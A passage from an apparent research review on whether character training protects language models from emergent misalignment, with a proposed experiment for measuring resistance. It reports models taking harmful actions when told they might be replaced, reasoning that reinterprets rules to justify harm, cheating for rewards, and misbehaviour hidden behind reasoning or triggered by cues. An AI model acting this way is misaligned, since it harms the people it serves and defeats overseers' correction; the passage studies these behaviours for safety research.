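This is what we would expect if training examples are evidence about a character. The conversations about cheese fit both explanations equally well, so they don't change the odds set by the documents, but they make the model act on whichever value was already more likely.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect in a more serious setting. They trained models on documents about why an AI should not put its own survival first, then on ordinary conversations that reflected those values. In tests where the models acted as email agents and were given information that they might be replaced, this training reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. A common alternative, which omits the documents and trains on conversations that include the assistant's reasoning, reduced the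 rates to 48% and 14%.

The advantage of the documents depended on how much of this friendly training followed. With up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B became nearly as safe without the documents as with them. Both versions had almost stopped misbehaving, so the test could no longer measure a difference between them, and the result does not show that the values from the documents had faded.

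Documents that explained the reasons behind rules also led to fewer excuses for breaking them. When Qwen2.5-32B was trained on documents about the rules alone, 20% of its reasoning in one analysis reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action. Adding explanations reduced this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12%. But in experiments by Khursheed, Morris and Roger, giving reasons for the rules made little difference once reinforcement learning rewarded breaking them. An explanation may help a model apply a rule when it has no strong incentive to break it, but help much less when training rewards breaking it.

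*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that synthetic document training does not inoculate a model against the emergent misalignment that comes from learning to cheat for rewards. In principle, documents could protect a model from hostile training by making an innocent or narrow explanation of the harmful examples more probable beforehand, similar to what inoculation prompting does with an instruction during training. Documents can determine which of two explanations a model adopts when the examples fit both, but they seem to have much less influence when the examples point towards a bad character.

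### Which pressures the studies applied

The table groups the later training in these studies by whether it ignored, rewarded or opposed the values in the documents.

| Pressure | Later training |
| --- | --- |
| Benign | Multiple-choice questions and Python (*Alignment Pretraining*); reasoning tasks (OpenAI); ordinary instructions (Brazilek and Tidmarsh); general post-training and school maths (Cho's team) |
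| Friendly | Rewards for harmless behaviour (Kutasov and colleagues); conversations that reflect the same values (Li and colleagues, Google DeepMind) |
| Hostile | Bad medical, financial and sports advice (*Alignment Pretraining*); learning to cheat for rewards (*Shallow Beliefs*) |

The post-training behind the figures of 9% and 34% falls between the first two groups. Most of it was unrelated to the values in the documents, but it included about 150,000 safety examples. These mainly taught the models to refuse harmful requests, so they did not directly reward the honesty and restraint that the documents described.

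Results were mixed under benign pressure and mostly good under friendly pressure, and neither hostile test showed that documents protected the model. Documents seem to give a model a better starting point, and in some cases help it learn what later examples are meant to teach. There is no good evidence yet that they make its character harder to corrupt. But there have been few hostile tests, and the one with the clearest comparison used small models and documents about a narrow range of behaviour. Neither Anthropic's researchers nor Cho's team fine-tuned their models on harmful data, so a fuller description of a character might still give a larger model more protection.

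## Whether measured strength predicts resistance, and how to test it

Studies of people score each person's moral identity and check whether higher scorers behave better. The average correlation is .22. Most experiments on models instead compare a few groups, such as models with and without character training. These comparisons can show whether one group resists drift better than another, but not whether scores on a character test predict drift.

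A test of character could correlate strongly with later alignment even if it could not distinguish one trained character from another. Birardi's group tested 12 Qwen models, 11 with trained characters and one baseline. After harmful training, the 11 had nearly the same alignment score, and the baseline scored about five points lower. If a test had given the baseline 0 before the harmful training and the other 11 random scores between 8 and 12, its correlation with later alignment would be about .9.

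### Studies that come close

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, in 17 models. Before fine-tuning, they recorded how often each model chose the misaligned answer to 200 multiple-choice questions about each kind. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 32 datasets and tested them for these kinds of misbehaviour.

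This starting rate was a poor predictor. When one case in which the misbehaviour increased was compared with one in which it didn't, the starting rate ranked the first higher only 41% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A forecaster that relied mainly on an AI's reading of the training data was right 80% of the time. But the starting rate measures how well a model behaves, not how firmly it holds its character, so a measure of strength itself might predict better.

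Measured strength could predict some of the variation in resistance. In a rough breakdown of the outcomes, differences between models accounted for up to 19% of the variation and differences between datasets for up to 33%. Another 40% depended on the particular pairing of model and dataset, though this includes noise. A model that resists bad medical advice may therefore not resist bad financial advice.

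Chen and colleagues also point out a trap. Within each kind of misbehaviour, the cases that got worse had tended to start slightly better, mostly because the starting rate is also part of the calculated change. If scores before and after training vary equally and correlate ρ, the correlation between starting score and change is

−√((1 − ρ) / 2)

With ρ = .5, this is −.5, even if strength of character plays no role. A test of strength should therefore use different questions from the test of drift.

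Other studies have made narrower predictions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict which questions it would later answer badly, and explained 20 to 50% of the variance. They compared questions rather than models. Tagade and Zhou report that a model's self-descriptions predict how well their remedies work, but they collected those descriptions after the harmful training and used only one model and two datasets.

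### How many models a test needs

To detect a true correlation r with 80% power at the usual significance level, the number of independent cases needed is

n ≈ (2.8 / arctanh r)² + 3

| True correlation | Independent cases needed |
| --- | --- |
| .22 | 160 |
| .40 | 47 |
| .50 | 29 |
| .70 | 14 |

With 12 models, a correlation must be about .58 or higher to be significant. If the true correlation were .22, a study of that size would find a significant result about 10% of the time, and any significant positive correlation would be at least 2.6 times the true value. Domingues and colleagues compared eight models, which raises the threshold to .71, and they did not measure strength beforehand.

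The correlation between measured strength and resistance could be larger in models than in people, because researchers can train characters of very different strengths and repeat each measurement thousands of times. But asking each model more questions makes its scores more precise without increasing the number of models in the sample.

Saving many checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in its training, doesn't help much either. Suppose researchers save 20 checkpoints from each of 12 models, and scores from the same model correlate .9. The 240 checkpoints are then worth about

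240 / (1 + 19 × .9) ≈ 13

independent cases. Checkpoints can also create a false correlation. If a character score and resistance both rise during training for separate reasons, they will rise together across the checkpoints of a single model.

In the forecasting study, Chen and colleagues analysed 2,336 combinations of model, dataset and misbehaviour. The starting rate seemed to add useful information (p = .003), but the result was no longer significant once they allowed for many combinations sharing a dataset (p = .09).

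### A test of strength and resistance

A better experiment would deliberately vary the strength of the models' character. Each model could receive 12,000 training examples, of which 0, 25, 50 or 100% teach an honest, caring character and the rest are neutral. All the models would get the same amount of training, so a difference between them could not come from extra training alone.

A mechanical task, such as the word counting that Tagade and Zhou used as a control, would be safer for the neutral examples than ordinary helpful conversations, which might strengthen the Assistant persona. They also merged the first adapter into the model before the second stage of training. Doing the same here would give every model the same kind of starting point.

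The experiment also needs a bad character, trained at the same three doses. Together with the all-neutral condition, this makes seven conditions. With four base models and seven separately trained copies of each combination, there would be

7 × 4 × 7 = 196

starting models. That is enough to detect a correlation of .22 even after subtracting the average for each combination of condition and base model. A smaller study could leave out the bad character and train three copies of each combination. Its 48 models could detect a correlation of about .41 after subtracting the base models' averages, but it couldn't separate strength from goodness.

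Before any harmful training, researchers would measure each model's strength in at least two ways, such as a depth test and the spread of the model's trait preferences. If the models that are strong on one measure are not strong on the other, a single score for strength makes little sense.

A third candidate is the width of a model's "safety basin". *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) uses this term for the region around a model's weights in which random changes leave its safety largely intact. Researchers could measure the width before fine-tuning, without using harmful data. It may not predict resistance well, though, because fine-tuning changes the weights in a particular direction rather than at random.

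Three copies of each starting model would then be fine-tuned, one on bad medical advice, one on careful medical advice and one on a harmless new skill. The third copy would show whether a resistant model can still learn. This makes 588 training runs, about three times as many as Domingues and colleagues needed for their harmful datasets and matched controls.

For the good character, drift is how much worse the copy trained on bad advice behaves than the copy trained on careful advice. For the bad character, researchers would instead measure how much training on careful advice improves its behavior, because bad advice already fits that character and would probably change it little. If strength itself gives resistance, higher doses of either character should reduce drift. If only good content protects a model, higher doses should reduce drift only for the good character.

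The 196 models would also let researchers test separately whether the training protects against drift and whether the score predicts it. If drift falls as the dose rises, the training protects. If models with higher scores drift less than others that had the same dose, the score predicts differences in drift that the training history does not. This second result may be hard to find, because copies trained in the same way could have almost identical characters. With only four base models, neither result would show much about models in general.

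### Measuring the drift

Researchers should measure drift on questions unrelated to medicine and along a direction in the activations that they fixed before any harmful training. A good starting point for the questions is the test set from Domingues and colleagues, who used 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour and left out any item from the same domain as the training data. A single overall rate would miss differences between models. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception.

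A claim that a model did not drift also needs a margin of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then trains models on known proportions of harmful data. When the method finds no drift, it gives the largest drift it could have missed. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers rather than from the judge, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would.

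The same study shows that a model can drift while appearing to resist. Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, behaved almost the same after training on 75% harmful medical advice as after training on correct advice alone. But its activations had moved steadily, and when Kaplan switched the reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the proportion of harmful data rose. Even filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text seemed to hide part of the drift. Tests of resistance should therefore be run with reasoning on and off.

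### Other reasons a model might look resistant

A model may drift less because its weights moved less. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a lower limit on how safe a fine-tuned model remains, and this limit falls as the weights move further from where they started. Earlier character training could shorten that distance for reasons unrelated to character, for instance by making later updates smaller.

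Researchers should record how far training moves each model's weights, then compare models both after the same number of training steps and at the same distance. Neither comparison is enough alone. If a strong character works by reducing how much harmful examples change the weights, comparing models only at equal distance would hide that benefit.

A model can also look resistant because it learned the harmful task less well. Suppose one model gives bad medical advice 50% of the time and misbehaves on 20% of other questions, while for a second model the figures are 25% and 10%. The second looks twice as resistant, but it may only have learned half as much. Zhang and colleagues found that broad misalignment usually grew as models fitted the harmful data better. None of the learning schedules they tried gave clearly better behaviour at the same or lower training loss. Models should therefore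 also be compared at points where they give bad medical advice equally often.

The training method and settings have to be the same throughout. *Objective Matters* (2026) found that two methods, one of which penalizes a model for moving away from its original predictions, caused less persona drift than others when Llama 3.1 8B was trained on many maths problems. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that safety scores often changed substantially with ordinary choices of training settings.

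A model's style may also affect the judge's ratings. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned small models on multiple-choice science questions. One model then answered safety questions with single letters, and the judging model classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A model's character could cause subtler errors. For example, a judge may mark down a harmless sarcastic answer or miss bad advice in a gentle one.

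Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when it rates the same model before and after training. They cancel out only if they stay the same, and fine-tuning often changes a model's style as well as its character. A second model could rewrite every answer in plain prose before the judge sees it, and people could check a sample to make sure the rewriting hasn't removed harmful content. Using two judges from different developers, as Domingues and colleagues did, would also help.

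### Resistance that disappears in familiar contexts

A model can pass all these tests and still misbehave when a question resembles its harmful training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment and found it after three common remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

They tested the first remedy in the recipe experiment that Evans described. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and it did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

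Harmless training afterwards worked better but not perfectly. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When it was also told to format its answers as Python strings, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction. A study that asked each model only a few hundred questions could easily miss a rate this low.

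In a test of inoculation prompting, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary data mixed with a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography. The biographical questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When asked for that format in testing, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Adding an instruction during training to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing mostly prevented this if the instruction was absent in testing. With the instruction present, the rate was nearly 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back.

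Some changes to the training data reduced the problem. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When they repeated that prompt during testing, 11.6% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, and 21.6% if another model had written them. Including written reasoning in similar training data lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

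Dubiński and colleagues did not test character training, but it could fail in the same way. A strong character might make a model treat the harmful examples as an exception, so that its usual behaviour stays good while a bad character appears in medical conversations. This would be better than misbehaving everywhere, but it would not be full resistance, because such cues bring out misbehaviour well beyond the original task.

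In the proposed experiment, researchers should therefore ask every unrelated question in at least two forms, one plain and one with cues from the harmful data, such as a clinic setting or the layout of a patient's question. The copies trained on careful medical advice should get the same questions, to show whether the cues alone cause bad answers. Researchers should also vary the cues from the character training, since a character could persist only when a prompt resembles the conversations used to train it. They would have to choose the cues before seeing any results, and even a long list could omit a cue that affects the answers.
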